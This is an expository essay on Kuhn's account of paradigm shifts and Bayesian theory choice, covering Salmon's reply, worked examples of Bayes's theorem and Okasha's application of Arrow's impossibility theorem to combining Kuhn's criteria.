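# Kuhn's paradigm shifts and Bayesian accounts of theory choice

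## Kuhn's picture of science and the basics of Bayesian reasoning

A paradigm shift is the replacement of one framework for scientific research by another that is incompatible with it. The American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn made the idea famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He held that a mature science alternates between long periods of research within a shared framework, which he called a paradigm, and revolutions, in which a community of scientists gives up its paradigm for a new one. He also held that no proof or fixed procedure settles a revolution.

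Bayesian accounts of theory choice are named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman who wrote on probability. On these accounts, a rational scientist expresses confidence in each theory as a probability and revises it by a rule as evidence arrives. This seems close to the fixed procedure whose existence Kuhn denied. Yet the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, argued that Bayes's theorem could resolve much of the dispute between Kuhn and the logical empiricists, philosophers who had tried to describe scientific reasoning using formal logic.

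### From Ptolemy to Copernicus

Kuhn's favourite illustration was the move from earth-centred to sun-centred astronomy. Greek astronomers developed the earlier system, above all Claudius Ptolemy, who lived in Alexandria in the second century AD. Ptolemy kept the earth at rest and had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved round a larger one. Astronomers could use this model to compute where Mars would be on a given night. No other ancient system predicted planetary positions as well, and Kuhn rated Ptolemy's predictions for the planets as good as those Copernicus made some fourteen centuries later.

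A success on this scale gives later researchers problems to work on as well as beliefs to hold. Ptolemy's predictions never quite matched the best observations, either for the planets or for the precession of the equinoxes (a slow drift of the sun's position among the stars at the start of spring), and his successors spent their careers reducing the mismatch. Kuhn called this kind of work normal science and compared it to solving puzzles. Someone doing a jigsaw assumes that a solution exists and accepts rules for reaching it, such as using all the pieces, keeping the plain side down and not forcing pieces together. If they can't finish the puzzle, the fault is theirs. Similarly, when an astronomer could not remove a discrepancy, his colleagues blamed him rather than the system of circles.

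Kuhn thought this apparent dogmatism was a large part of why science works. Scientists who take their foundations for granted can study a small area of nature in a detail that nobody would otherwise attempt, and their precision lets them notice when something has gone wrong. An anomaly is a result that the paradigm led scientists not to expect and that resists explanation within it. There are always some anomalies, and most are eventually resolved. Kuhn saw no sharp line between a puzzle and an anomaly. For example, most other astronomers saw the discrepancies in Ptolemy's system as work still to do, but Copernicus saw them as evidence against the system.

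Persistent anomalies sometimes make a community lose confidence in its paradigm, which puts the field in crisis. In Kuhn's account, astronomers could always remove a discrepancy by adjusting the circles in Ptolemy's system, but the correction tended to produce another elsewhere, and over the centuries the system's complexity grew much faster than its accuracy. Domenico da Novara, who worked with Copernicus, held that no system so cumbersome and inaccurate could be true of nature. Copernicus himself compared the astronomy he had inherited to a monster put together from the limbs of different models. Outside pressure to reform the calendar made things worse, since the reform depended on getting precession right. Historians have disputed parts of this story, particularly how deep the crisis went. Kuhn found support for the importance of crisis in the fate of Aristarchus, a Greek astronomer who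 had proposed a sun-centred system in the third century BC. Hardly anyone accepted it at a time when the earth-centred view was far more reasonable and had no problems that a moving earth would have solved.

A scientific revolution, in Kuhn's sense, is the replacement of a paradigm by an incompatible one. The Copernican revolution took a long time. The system Copernicus published in 1543 was neither simpler nor more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it did not directly improve the calendar. It also destroyed the accepted explanation of why things on earth move as they do, and Copernicus had no replacement. It won few converts for almost a century after his death. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed a compromise that was geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's system but kept the earth still. Opinion changed partly because of the telescope, which some sixty years after Copernicus's death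 showed mountains on the moon and phases of Venus, as his theory had suggested it might. These observations especially persuaded non-astronomers. A major factor for professional astronomers was a set of planetary tables by Johannes Kepler that were clearly more accurate than any computed from Ptolemy's system. Kepler's own reasons for becoming a Copernican had included a kind of sun worship.

After the revolution, a new normal science began, with its own puzzles. For example, if the earth travels around the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, and astronomers built special telescopes to detect this shift.

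Kuhn later qualified this scheme. In a 1969 postscript, he wrote that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but does not have to. He also stressed that revolutions can be small, involving a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people, and that outsiders may not notice them. For example, the discovery of X-rays upset physicists who worked on cathode-ray tubes, while astronomers simply added X-rays to the known kinds of radiation.

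### Two senses of "paradigm"

In the same postscript, Kuhn clarified the book's central term, "paradigm". Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, had counted at least twenty-two different uses of it. Kuhn attributed most of the differences to inconsistent style and kept two uses.

In the broad sense, a paradigm is the whole set of commitments that members of a scientific community share, including laws, beliefs about what sorts of things exist, values and techniques. These commitments explain why the members understand one another so well and mostly agree in their professional judgements. Kuhn suggested calling this set the "disciplinary matrix". People usually mean "paradigm" in this sense when they speak of one paradigm replacing another.

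In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an "exemplar", a solved problem that serves as a model for solving others, such as Ptolemy's computation of planetary positions. Students learn a science by working through exemplars in textbooks and laboratories, and then by coming to see new problems as similar to them. Kuhn thought this sense was the deeper of the two because shared exemplars can hold a field together without shared rules. For example, a community can agree that Newton solved a problem without agreeing on how to state what makes his solution good.

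Scientists also use models to judge new theories, which is why the narrow sense matters for theory choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* gives the example of gravity. Many readers in the seventeenth century thought Newton's account was poor because it had bodies attracting each other across empty space with no mechanism in between. Descartes had at least proposed that whirlpools of matter carried the planets round. Once Newton's theory had become the model, the lack of a mechanism was no longer a serious objection. Coulomb's later law of electrical attraction also lacked one, and physicists counted its resemblance to Newton's equation in its favour.

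### Why no proof settles a revolution

The gravity example illustrates one of Kuhn's reasons for denying that proof can settle a choice between paradigms. The two sides do not fully agree on what a theory has to explain, so they cannot just count solved problems and compare totals. They may also differ over the meaning of their terms and over what they observe. Kuhn called these difficulties incommensurability. Each side also relies on its own paradigm when arguing for it. Kuhn granted that such a circular argument can be very persuasive, since it gives outsiders a clear view of what research would be like within the paradigm. But he denied that anyone could make it "logically or even probabilistically compelling" for people who refuse to step into the circle. The word "probabilistically" extends his denial from strict proof to the sort of reasoning that Bayesians recommend.

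The arguments that look decisive in a textbook often did not exist during the debate. Foucault's pendulum, which demonstrates the rotation of the earth, dates from the middle of the nineteenth century, when astronomers already accepted that the earth rotates. Early on, the new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems, most of them imperfectly, while the old one has a long record of success. Kuhn wrote that a decision to change sides at that stage "can only be made on faith," because it relies on future results and goes against much of the present evidence.

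Kuhn still thought that evidence mattered. Observation and experiment rule out a great many beliefs, and he considered arguments about problem-solving scientists' most persuasive. He thought that one argument or another eventually wins over most of the profession, though no single argument should win over everyone. Some scientists keep to the old paradigm after most of their colleagues have left it. Kuhn thought the chemist Joseph Priestley, who never accepted the oxygen theory of combustion, was unreasonable to resist for as long as he did, but maintained that a historian will find no point at which such resistance becomes illogical or unscientific.

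Many philosophers took all this to mean that science is irrational at its most important moments. Imre Lakatos, who co-edited the best-known volume of essays on Kuhn's work, charged him with turning scientific revolutions into a matter of mob psychology. Kuhn had invited the charge by writing of conversion and faith, and by comparing scientific revolutions to political ones, in which the parties fall back on mass persuasion. More fundamentally, philosophers at the time generally took rationality to consist in following rules of logic or scientific method, so they saw a choice not governed by rules as one made without reasons.

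Choosing a theory without explicit rules need not be irrational. As the Encyclopedia entry points out, people recognize a family likeness between two sisters without applying any rule they could state, and nobody calls them irrational for it. The accusation of irrationality astonished Kuhn. According to Salmon, he had meant that the considered decision of a community of trained scientists is the best available standard of rationality, and he went on to list five criteria that such a community shares (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness). But these criteria give little guidance on how much any piece of evidence should change scientists' views.

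### Degrees of belief and Bayes's theorem

An older answer was to deduce a prediction from the theory, check it, and count the theory as confirmed if the prediction came true. Salmon pointed out that this procedure ignores rival theories that might have yielded the same prediction, takes no account of how plausible the theory was to begin with, and fails for statistical theories, which make an outcome more or less probable without entailing it. Some leading logical empiricists, including Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, turned to Bayes's theorem instead.

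The most popular version of the Bayesian account starts from degrees of belief, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how confident a person is that something is true. These numbers have to be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For instance, the degrees of belief in a statement and in its negation must add up to 1. The usual argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose someone has a degree of belief of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't, and treats these numbers as fair prices. She will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

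Coherence is a weak requirement. As Salmon remarked, a scientist can meet it and still think a theory improbable because he has a hangover. Salmon wanted the starting numbers to reflect a scientist's relevant experience of what kinds of hypothesis tend to succeed. His example is an old argument that makes the inverse-square law of gravity plausible before anyone has tested it. If the force spreads evenly in all directions from a body, it must cover a sphere whose surface grows as the square of the distance, so it should weaken in the same proportion.

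Bayes's theorem connects a starting point of this kind with new evidence. Write T for a theory, E for a piece of evidence, and P(T | E) for the probability of T given E. Then

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

P(T) is the prior probability, the degree of belief in the theory before taking the evidence into account. P(E | T) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence is if the theory is true. P(T | E) is the posterior probability, the degree of belief in the theory after taking the evidence into account. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which equals the sum of each theory's prior multiplied by its likelihood. Strictly, every term also depends on background knowledge, which Salmon writes as B and shorter versions of the formula leave out.

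Salmon introduced Bayes's theorem with a factory that makes can openers. A new machine produces 5,000 a day, of which 1 percent are defective, and an old machine produces 1,000 a day, of which 3 percent are defective. Someone picks a can opener at random from the day's output and finds it defective. The probability that it came from the new machine is 5/8, because that machine made 50 of the day's 80 defective can openers. Its defect rate is only a third of the old machine's, but it makes five times as many can openers. The answer therefore depends on both the likelihoods (the defect rates) and the priors (each machine's share of the output).

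The arithmetic is the same for two scientific theories. Suppose an old theory has a prior of 0.8 and a new one has a prior of 0.2, and assume for the moment that one of them must be true. An experiment gives a result that had a probability of 0.1 under the old theory and 0.8 under the new one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the old theory and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the new one. These add up to 0.24, which is P(E). Dividing each product by this total gives posteriors of 1/3 for the old theory and 2/3 for the new one, so this single result has made the new theory more probable than the old.

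There is a quicker way to do the sum. Write out the theorem once for each theory and divide one equation by the other. P(E) appears in both and cancels, leaving

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = P(T₁) / P(T₂) × P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The old theory starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favor and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 8, so the posterior odds are 4 to 8, or 1 to 2, which agrees with the posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3. The odds form is quick to use, and it separates what a scientist believed before the experiment from the effect of the experimental result. It can also compare two theories when there may be others, though it then gives only their probabilities relative to each other.

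None of this is controversial so far, because Bayes's theorem is a mathematical result about a person's degrees of belief at one time. It does not by itself settle what she should believe later. For that, Bayesians add a rule called conditionalization, which says that a person who learns E, and nothing else, should make her new degree of belief in T equal to her old degree of belief in T conditional on E. Before the experiment, the scientist's degree of belief in the old theory, conditional on a certain result, was 1/3. If she gets that result and conditionalizes, 1/3 becomes her actual degree of belief in the theory and her prior for the next experiment. If a second result favours the new theory by the same ratio of 8 to 1, and is independent of the first given either theory, the odds on the old theory move from 1:2 to 1:16, and its probability falls to about 6 percent.

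The theorem also accounts for Kuhn's observation that successful predictions are especially persuasive when they are unexpected. When a theory entails the evidence, the likelihood is 1 and the posterior is the prior divided by P(E), so the less expected the evidence was, the more it raises the theory's probability. In the early nineteenth century, Siméon Poisson, an opponent of Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, showed that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk, which he considered absurd. When Fresnel showed that the spot was there, French resistance to his theory collapsed.

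### What the rule takes for granted

In the can-opener factory, everyone knows that there are two machines, what a defective can opener looks like, and how often each machine produces a defective one. During a scientific revolution, scientists may disagree about any of the assumptions that Bayesian updating requires.

The first of these is a fixed list of theories. Conditionalization redistributes probability among hypotheses that a person already has in mind. It has no step for adding a new one, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Salmon completed the list with a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of the theories formulated so far is true, but this does not supply the missing theory. Kuhn had made a related complaint in 1962 about proposals to compare a theory with every other imaginable theory that fits the same data. He argued that scientists imagine alternatives from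 within some tradition of research, so they never have access to all the possible ones.

Using the theorem to compare two theories also requires their supporters to describe the evidence in the same way, since the same E appears in both likelihoods. Kuhn doubted that a neutral language for observations exists. Galileo saw a pendulum repeating its motion, while a follower of Aristotle saw a heavy body whose chain kept it from falling freely. If they cannot agree on how to describe what happened, it is unclear which proposition they should conditionalize on.

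A Bayesian must also be able to compute the likelihoods. "Ptolemaic astronomy" covers many arrangements of circles, each with its own prediction for the position of Mars, so the probability of an observed position depends on which arrangements one considers and how one weights them. A young paradigm, by contrast, makes too few definite predictions. Copernicus had no worked-out physics for a moving earth, so it was hard to say what his theory implied about a stone dropped from a tower.

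Shared background knowledge, Salmon's B, may be the hardest of the four to secure. For most educated people in the sixteenth century, it included Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe and the earth rests there. Given that physics, Copernicus's hypothesis was close to impossible even before any astronomical evidence was considered. Kuhn also suggested that a fixed position was part of what people meant by "earth", so those who called Copernicus mad were not simply making a mistake. To consider Copernicus's theory fairly, an astronomer had to become unsure of some things he had treated as known. Conditionalization does not allow this, because a statement that reaches probability 1 keeps it through every later update.

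## Combining Kuhn's criteria into one verdict

Kuhn's fullest answer to the charge of irrationality was *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), an essay about five characteristics that scientists look for in a theory. He thought that scientists share these criteria but can still reasonably choose different theories. Bayesians therefore need to find a place for each criterion in Bayes's theorem and explain how the theorem combines all five into one verdict.

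### Why the criteria do not settle the choice

Kuhn's five criteria are:

- Accuracy: the theory's consequences agree with existing experiments and observations.
- Consistency: the theory does not contradict itself, or other accepted theories about related parts of nature.
- Scope: its consequences extend far beyond the facts that its inventors first wanted to explain.
- Simplicity: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected.
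- Fruitfulness: it leads scientists to new phenomena, or to unnoticed relationships among known ones.

Kuhn did not claim that the list was complete and, except for fruitfulness, he considered it quite standard.

Two scientists can accept all of Kuhn's criteria and still apply them differently, because the criteria are imprecise. For example, Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in one sense but not in another. Predicting where Mars would be next month took about as much arithmetic with either system. But a rough explanation of how the planets move, including why they sometimes appear to go backwards, needed one circle per planet with Copernicus and two with Ptolemy. Kuhn considered this second kind of simplicity vital to the choices that Kepler and Galileo made, although it was not the kind that came most naturally to professional astronomers, whose job was to compute positions.

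Accuracy is less ambiguous, and Kuhn thought it came closest to being decisive, but it often favors one theory on some facts and its rival on others. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which supporters of the older theory, that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, had hardly tried to explain. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals are much more alike than their ores are, and the oxygen theory couldn't. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more without help from the list of criteria.

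The criteria also conflict with one another. In the sixteenth century, consistency favoured Ptolemy, since accepted physics relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity, in Kepler's sense, favoured Copernicus, and accuracy favoured neither. Kuhn pointed out that Kepler would never have made the sun-centred system more accurate if nobody had had another reason to prefer it. So astronomers who always chose the more accurate theory could have ended up with less accurate theories in the long run.

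### One algorithm or many

Kuhn thought that philosophers had made no progress in finding the correct weights for the criteria, and he doubted that probabilities would help. In a passage that Salmon quotes, he was willing to suppose that each scientist uses "some Bayesian algorithm" to compute P(T | E) from evidence available to the whole profession. But he thought that rational scientists could use different algorithms and get different numbers.

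Salmon suggested that scientists may instead use the same algorithm, Bayes's theorem, but put different numbers into it. In the experiment whose result favours the new theory by 8 to 1, a scientist who began with odds of 4 to 1 on the old theory ends with odds of 1 to 2. A more conservative colleague who began with odds of 20 to 1 ends with odds of 20 to 8, a probability of about 71 percent for the old theory. They prefer different theories after seeing the same result, though both have applied the theorem correctly.

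By the same arithmetic, a scientist should switch to the new theory when the likelihood ratio in its favour is greater than the prior odds against it. The first scientist should switch if the ratio is above 4, and the second only if it is above 20. Salmon noted that if both theories entail the result, both likelihoods are 1, so the result can't change anyone's preference.

Is this really a disagreement with Kuhn? If an "algorithm" is whatever takes a person from the shared evidence to a verdict, then two scientists with different priors have different algorithms, and Kuhn was right. Salmon himself called the algorithms trivial and thought that the important thing was the scientific judgement behind the numbers. His proposal does add a constraint, however. A scientist who has committed herself to priors and likelihoods has no further freedom to decide how heavily to weigh the evidence, and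 a colleague who disagrees with her conclusion can ask which number is responsible. (Whether further evidence should bring them together is a separate question.)

### Priors as a record of success

Salmon required priors to reflect experience, so he treated a prior as an estimate of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed. He described pragmatic, formal and material grounds for these estimates.

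Pragmatic grounds concern where a hypothesis comes from. Hypotheses that serious scientists propose in earnest have some chance of success, while those of cranks have almost none, and Salmon thought it fair to be wary of people writing outside their field. His example was *Dianetics*, a book about the mind by L. Ron Hubbard, an engineer with no training in psychology. Formal grounds concern a hypothesis's logical relations to accepted theories. For instance, Immanuel Velikovsky explained biblical miracles by astronomical events that would have violated the law of conservation of angular momentum, and Salmon thought this alone made Velikovsky's explanations utterly implausible.

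Material grounds concern what the hypothesis is about, and include simplicity, symmetry and analogy. Louis de Broglie reasoned that matter, like light, might have both wave and particle properties, and proposed that particles of matter have wavelengths. Salmon thought the value of simplicity depended on the field. In physics, he cited a suggestion that quarks are less plausible as fundamental particles the more types of them there are. But the psychologist Michael Motley found Freud's theory of slips of the tongue too simple. When Motley's six-year-old daughter asked for help cutting up her "meef", she had more likely combined "meat" and "beef" than revealed a repressed anxiety. According to Salmon, specialists learn from long experience how much simplicity to expect in their field, and could not write all of that experience down.

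Salmon's account also helps with a complaint about Kuhn calling the criteria "values". As *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* points out, two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them must be wrong. An essay for a seminar at the University of Pittsburgh (2011) extends the complaint with the example of a cult that has an elaborate doctrine. Its members could also share a stable set of values, find them vague and conflicting, and argue about them seriously, so Kuhn's description would fit them as well as it fits scientists. On this view, Kuhn did not explain why accurate and consistent theories are more likely to be true. Salmon's account at least has room for such an explanation, because how often simple hypotheses have succeeded in a given field is a factual question.

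That question is hard to answer. Salmon admitted that the approach faces enormous difficulties. One of them, that every hypothesis belongs to many classes, is especially serious in a revolution. Copernicus's system was both a geometrically elegant proposal and one that contradicted well-established physics. These two classes of proposal may have very different track records, and astronomers who disagreed about Copernicus were partly disagreeing about which class to put his system in.

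Experience can also mislead. After Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, anyone with a compass could have discovered that an electric current moves a magnetic needle, but nobody did until Hans Christian Oersted in 1820. Salmon mentioned a good empirical reason for the delay, that a static charge has no effect on a needle, but he mainly blamed a metaphysical picture inherited from Descartes. He attributed Oersted's attempt to his sympathy for *Naturphilosophie*, a Romantic philosophy of nature. Salmon presented this as a warning about prejudice. But Oersted's unusual philosophical commitments also led to a discovery, so a field in which everyone had the same well-founded priors might have been worse off.

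### Where each criterion goes

Consistency is the easiest of Kuhn's five criteria to fit into Bayes' theorem. A theory's prior drops to zero if someone finds a contradiction within it. A theory is implausible if it conflicts with another accepted theory, and has a high prior if it follows from one. Looser fit also counts, such as the resemblance between the laws of electrical attraction and gravity. Simplicity also goes into the prior, though its importance varies from field to field.

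Fruitfulness affects a Bayesian assessment in three ways. A theory that unifies many apparently different phenomena, as Newton's did, gets a higher prior because so much success is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a theory predicts something unexpected, such as Poisson's bright spot, and it is then observed, the low probability of that evidence raises the theory's posterior. A theory can also be fruitful by suggesting good auxiliary hypotheses when its predictions fail, as Newtonian mechanics did when astronomers explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by positing another planet.

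Salmon largely set accuracy and scope aside. He divided accuracy into precision and closeness to the truth. He called precision an informational virtue, because a theory that gives the hour and exact path of an eclipse provides more knowledge than one that gives only the day and the continent. He thought scientists could sacrifice some closeness to the truth for convenience. General relativity corrects Newton's figure for the slow turning of the earth's orbit by 3.8 seconds of arc per century, but astronomers usually ignore the correction because Newton's theory takes far less computing. Salmon considered scope informational too. He thought that a theory with greater scope provides more information about the world, which is a reason to want it but not evidence that it is true.

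In a shorter paper of the same year, *The Appraisal of Theories* (1990), Salmon instead put accuracy, scope and fruitfulness into the likelihoods. He argued that a false theory would be unlikely to agree with the results of many experiments, or to extend successfully to facts its inventors had not considered.

The shorter paper's treatment of accuracy is more convincing. Suppose one theory predicts only the day of an eclipse, with every hour equally likely, while another predicts the hour. If the eclipse comes at that hour, the likelihood is 1 for the second theory and 1/24 for the first, so the odds favoring the second over the first rise by a factor of 24. An eclipse at any other hour would have refuted the second theory. Bayes's theorem therefore rewards precision when the precise prediction comes true, but scope is more difficult to treat.

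### Scope against probability

Suppose that one theory entails another. Salmon's example is Newton's mechanics, which entails Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion if one ignores some small corrections. Call Newton's theory N and the combination of Galileo's and Kepler's laws K. Whenever N is true, K is true as well, but K might be true without N. It follows that

P(N) ≤ P(K)

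If a physicist gives K a probability of 0.9, she can give N at most 0.9, and she will presumably give it less, since N makes claims about tides and comets that could be wrong even if K is right. Observations of tides may bring N's probability very close to K's, but no evidence can make it higher, because P(N | E) ≤ P(K | E) for every possible E. Physicists nevertheless preferred Newton's theory, and Salmon agreed that they were right to. A goal of science is to increase knowledge, so scientists should sometimes accept a greater risk of error to learn more.

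Salmon pointed out that this problem is smaller in Kuhn's cases, because the theories that compete in a revolution are incompatible. Neither entails the other, so a theory of wide scope can easily be more probable than a narrow rival. Two incompatible theories might do equally well on the planets, for example, while only one covers the tides. If the tidal observations have a likelihood of 0.9 on the wider theory and 0.1 on the narrower one, they multiply the odds in favor of the wider theory by 9. The wider theory gains because it gets the tides right, not because of its scope as such, and it would have become less probable if it had got them wrong. It is also unclear how to measure the scope of incompatible theories. Salmon cites work by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showing that Karl Popper's attempts to do so fail.

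The same difficulty arises within each theory. The weaker claim that Newton's laws hold for the planets is at least as probable as the full theory, but hardly any physicist would choose it over the full theory. Choosing the most probable claim therefore gives the wrong answer, even when the probabilities are reasonable.

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought this exposed a general fault in Bayesian philosophy of science. In *How about Bust?* (1997), he argued that scientists care mainly about how many problems a theory solves, and that it is at least as bad for a theory to leave well-known facts in its domain unexplained as to be improbable. His main example is Uranus. In the 1840s astronomers knew that the planet strayed from the path they had computed using Newton's mechanics and the assumption that no other large body was nearby. Newton's mechanics was much more probable than that assumption,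 so according to Laudan, Bayesians can keep the mechanics, drop the assumption and stop there. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier instead worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. Laudan objects that Bayesians have no reason to insist on this work, since the theory was probable enough without it.

Laudan's claim is too strong. Astronomers who looked for Neptune were collecting evidence that could have substantially raised or lowered the probability of Newton's theory, and a Bayesian can easily explain why someone would want that evidence. Laudan conceded in a footnote that Bayesians could find reasons to go on. But he is right that a high posterior probability doesn't measure how much a theory explains, so someone who wants explanations needs to consider that separately.

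Laudan himself proposed comparing a theory only with its known rivals. Scientists should accept it if it has passed tests that none of the rivals has passed, and has no anomalies that the rivals avoid. This brings scope back in, because a theory loses if a rival explains something that it can't. By this rule, chemists in the 1780s would have found neither theory acceptable, because the oxygen theory explained the weights and the phlogiston theory explained the likeness of metals. Laudan's rule works when one theory is better in every respect, which is not true in the cases that interested Kuhn.

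### Criteria as voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, asked whether any rule could handle such cases. He noticed that combining criteria has the same structure as an election, with the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. Each criterion ranks the theories (from most to least accurate, say), and the scientist has to combine these rankings into an overall one, as a voting procedure does. An ambiguous criterion can be split. Simplicity, for instance, becomes two voters, one for the number of circles and the other for the labour of computing.

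The obvious procedure is majority rule. Here it is with three theories and three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and scope, and B beats C on accuracy and simplicity. But C beats A on simplicity and scope, even though the first two verdicts suggest that A should beat C. The majority verdicts form a cycle, so there is no best theory.

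Perhaps another rule would do better. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this question for elections in 1951. He laid down four conditions, which Okasha translated for theories as follows:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one theory above another, so does the rule.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
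- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion gets its way whenever it ranks one theory above another.

Each condition looks reasonable. Yet Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, no rule satisfies all four.

For three theories and three criteria the proof is short. Suppose that in some case a group of criteria ranks X above Y, all the other criteria rank Y above X, and the rule ranks X above Y. Then the rule follows the group's ranking on every pair of theories. Suppose the group ranks X first, Y second and a third theory Z last, while the other criteria put Y above both X and Z. The rule puts X above Y, as before, and Y above Z, because all the criteria agree on that. It must therefore put X above Z, however the other criteria order those two. By independence, it will do so whenever the group ranks X above Z. Similar steps cover the other pairs.

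Suppose accuracy ranks the theories A, B, C, while simplicity and scope both rank them B, C, A. All three criteria put B above C, so the rule does too. If the rule puts A above C, it follows accuracy against the other two, so accuracy is a dictator. Otherwise it must put B above A, following simplicity and scope against accuracy, and so it must follow those two whenever they agree on a pair. In the earlier table, both rank C above A, so the rule must as well. If it also puts B above A there, it follows simplicity against the other two, so simplicity is a dictator. If it doesn't, it must put C above B, which only scope does, so scope is a dictator.

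Some familiar rules avoid the circle by breaking a condition. One such rule gives each theory two points for each first place and one for each second. In the table, every theory then gets three points. Now suppose C turns out to be less simple than A, so the simplicity ranking becomes B, A, C. A rises to four points and B stays at three, so A now ranks above B, although no criterion has changed its ranking of A against B. This violates independence.

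Okasha's result differs from Kuhn's claim, though both can be summarized as "there is no algorithm" for theory choice. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways of combining the criteria and no way to pick one. If Arrow's conditions are right, no way of combining them is acceptable. Kuhn could then no longer tell his critics that two scientists who weight the criteria differently are both rational, because every possible weighting would break a basic requirement of reason.

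### Ways out

The theorem does not apply when there are only two theories, as in most of Kuhn's examples. Okasha did not think this solved the problem, since scientists often have more options. For example, if two quantities vary together, the first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, or something else might cause both. Even the Copernican revolution had a third candidate, Tycho's system, which Salmon thought was clearly the best available until Newton.

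An empiricist might also accept fit with the data as a dictator, letting it decide whenever it can and using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain measurement errors. A sufficiently complicated curve will pass through every point on a graph, errors included, but will usually predict the next point badly. A somewhat worse fit can therefore be preferable.

Cosstick writes in *Helpful Scientific Rationality* that Okasha's argument started a research programme to find ways to avoid its conclusion. Michael Morreau challenged the requirement that the rule handle every possible set of rankings. Voters can order candidates however they like, but a given set of theories can be ranked by accuracy and simplicity in only a few ways. The number of circles in Copernicus's system, for example, is fixed. Morreau concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to Kuhn's main example,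 the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy. This seems right for a rule that only has to handle one historical case. It is less helpful for someone who wants a general method, which would have to handle theories that nobody has proposed yet and that could be ranked in almost any way.

Bradley argued that Okasha's conclusion does not follow on a suitably nuanced view of what scientific rationality demands, and that the resulting picture is close to Kuhn's own.

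Okasha's preferred way around Arrow's result comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that Arrow's rules use very little information. A ranking shows that theory A is more accurate than theory B, but not whether it is slightly or vastly more accurate. Sen replaced rankings with numbers and showed that knowing the size of the differences within each criterion is not enough. One must also compare across criteria, though a modest comparison is sufficient. If accuracy and scope each have a scale with a natural zero and no negative values, a scientist can say that one theory has 10 percent less scope than another but is 15 percent more accurate. Some rules, such as multiplying the scores, then satisfy counterparts of Arrow's conditions. Changing the units of either scale multiplies every theory's product by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

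Statisticians have explicit rules of this type. The Akaike criterion, for choosing between equations that describe a set of data, scores each equation by taking the logarithm of its likelihood and subtracting the number of adjustable constants. A straight line has two such constants and a parabola has three, so the parabola scores higher only if it raises the logarithm by more than 1, which means making the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. The criterion therefore specifies how much the fit must improve to justify a given loss of simplicity, and statisticians have arguments for why it should be this amount.

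It is hard to imagine a similar rate for Copernicus and Ptolemy. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, denied that Sen's strategy is compelling for theory choice, and Okasha had already conceded much of this. He thought fruitfulness probably allows only a ranking, and that rankings may be all scientists can get for the large-scale choices Kuhn wrote about. Okasha later replied to both Morreau and Stegenga, defending the comparison with elections. Rizza (2014), in *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, agreed with Okasha that the trouble comes from a lack of information but thought he had looked for the missing information in the wrong place.

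Grading theories may be a compromise between merely ranking them and assigning exact numbers. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes to avoid the impossibility by using a shared vocabulary for all the criteria. For instance, a scientist might grade each theory as good, fair or poor on accuracy, and use the same grades for simplicity. Boyer-Kassem (2026) has recently returned to this idea in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Grades contain more information than rankings, since a theory can come last and still be good. But if "good" accuracy is to count for as much as "good" simplicity, someone has to decide how accurate and how simple a theory must be to earn those grades, which is much the same as deciding on weights.

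### Does Bayesian scoring escape the theorem?

A Bayesian ranks theories by multiplying each theory's prior by its likelihood. Okasha treated these two numbers as the voters and checked the result against the conditions. A theory that is higher on both ranks higher overall. The order of two theories depends only on their own priors and likelihoods. Neither number is a dictator, since a large enough advantage in one can outweigh a disadvantage in the other.

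Bayesians escape the impossibility because they use the actual values of the probabilities and not just their order. They also restrict the domain, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and the priors cannot add up to more than 1. But Okasha proved that even with this restriction, the impossibility would return if Bayesians used only the order. Suppose that three theories have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the evidence has likelihoods of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.01, so the second theory wins. If the priors change to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the rankings of the priors and likelihoods stay the same, but the products become 0.16, 0.075 and 0.005, so the first theory wins.

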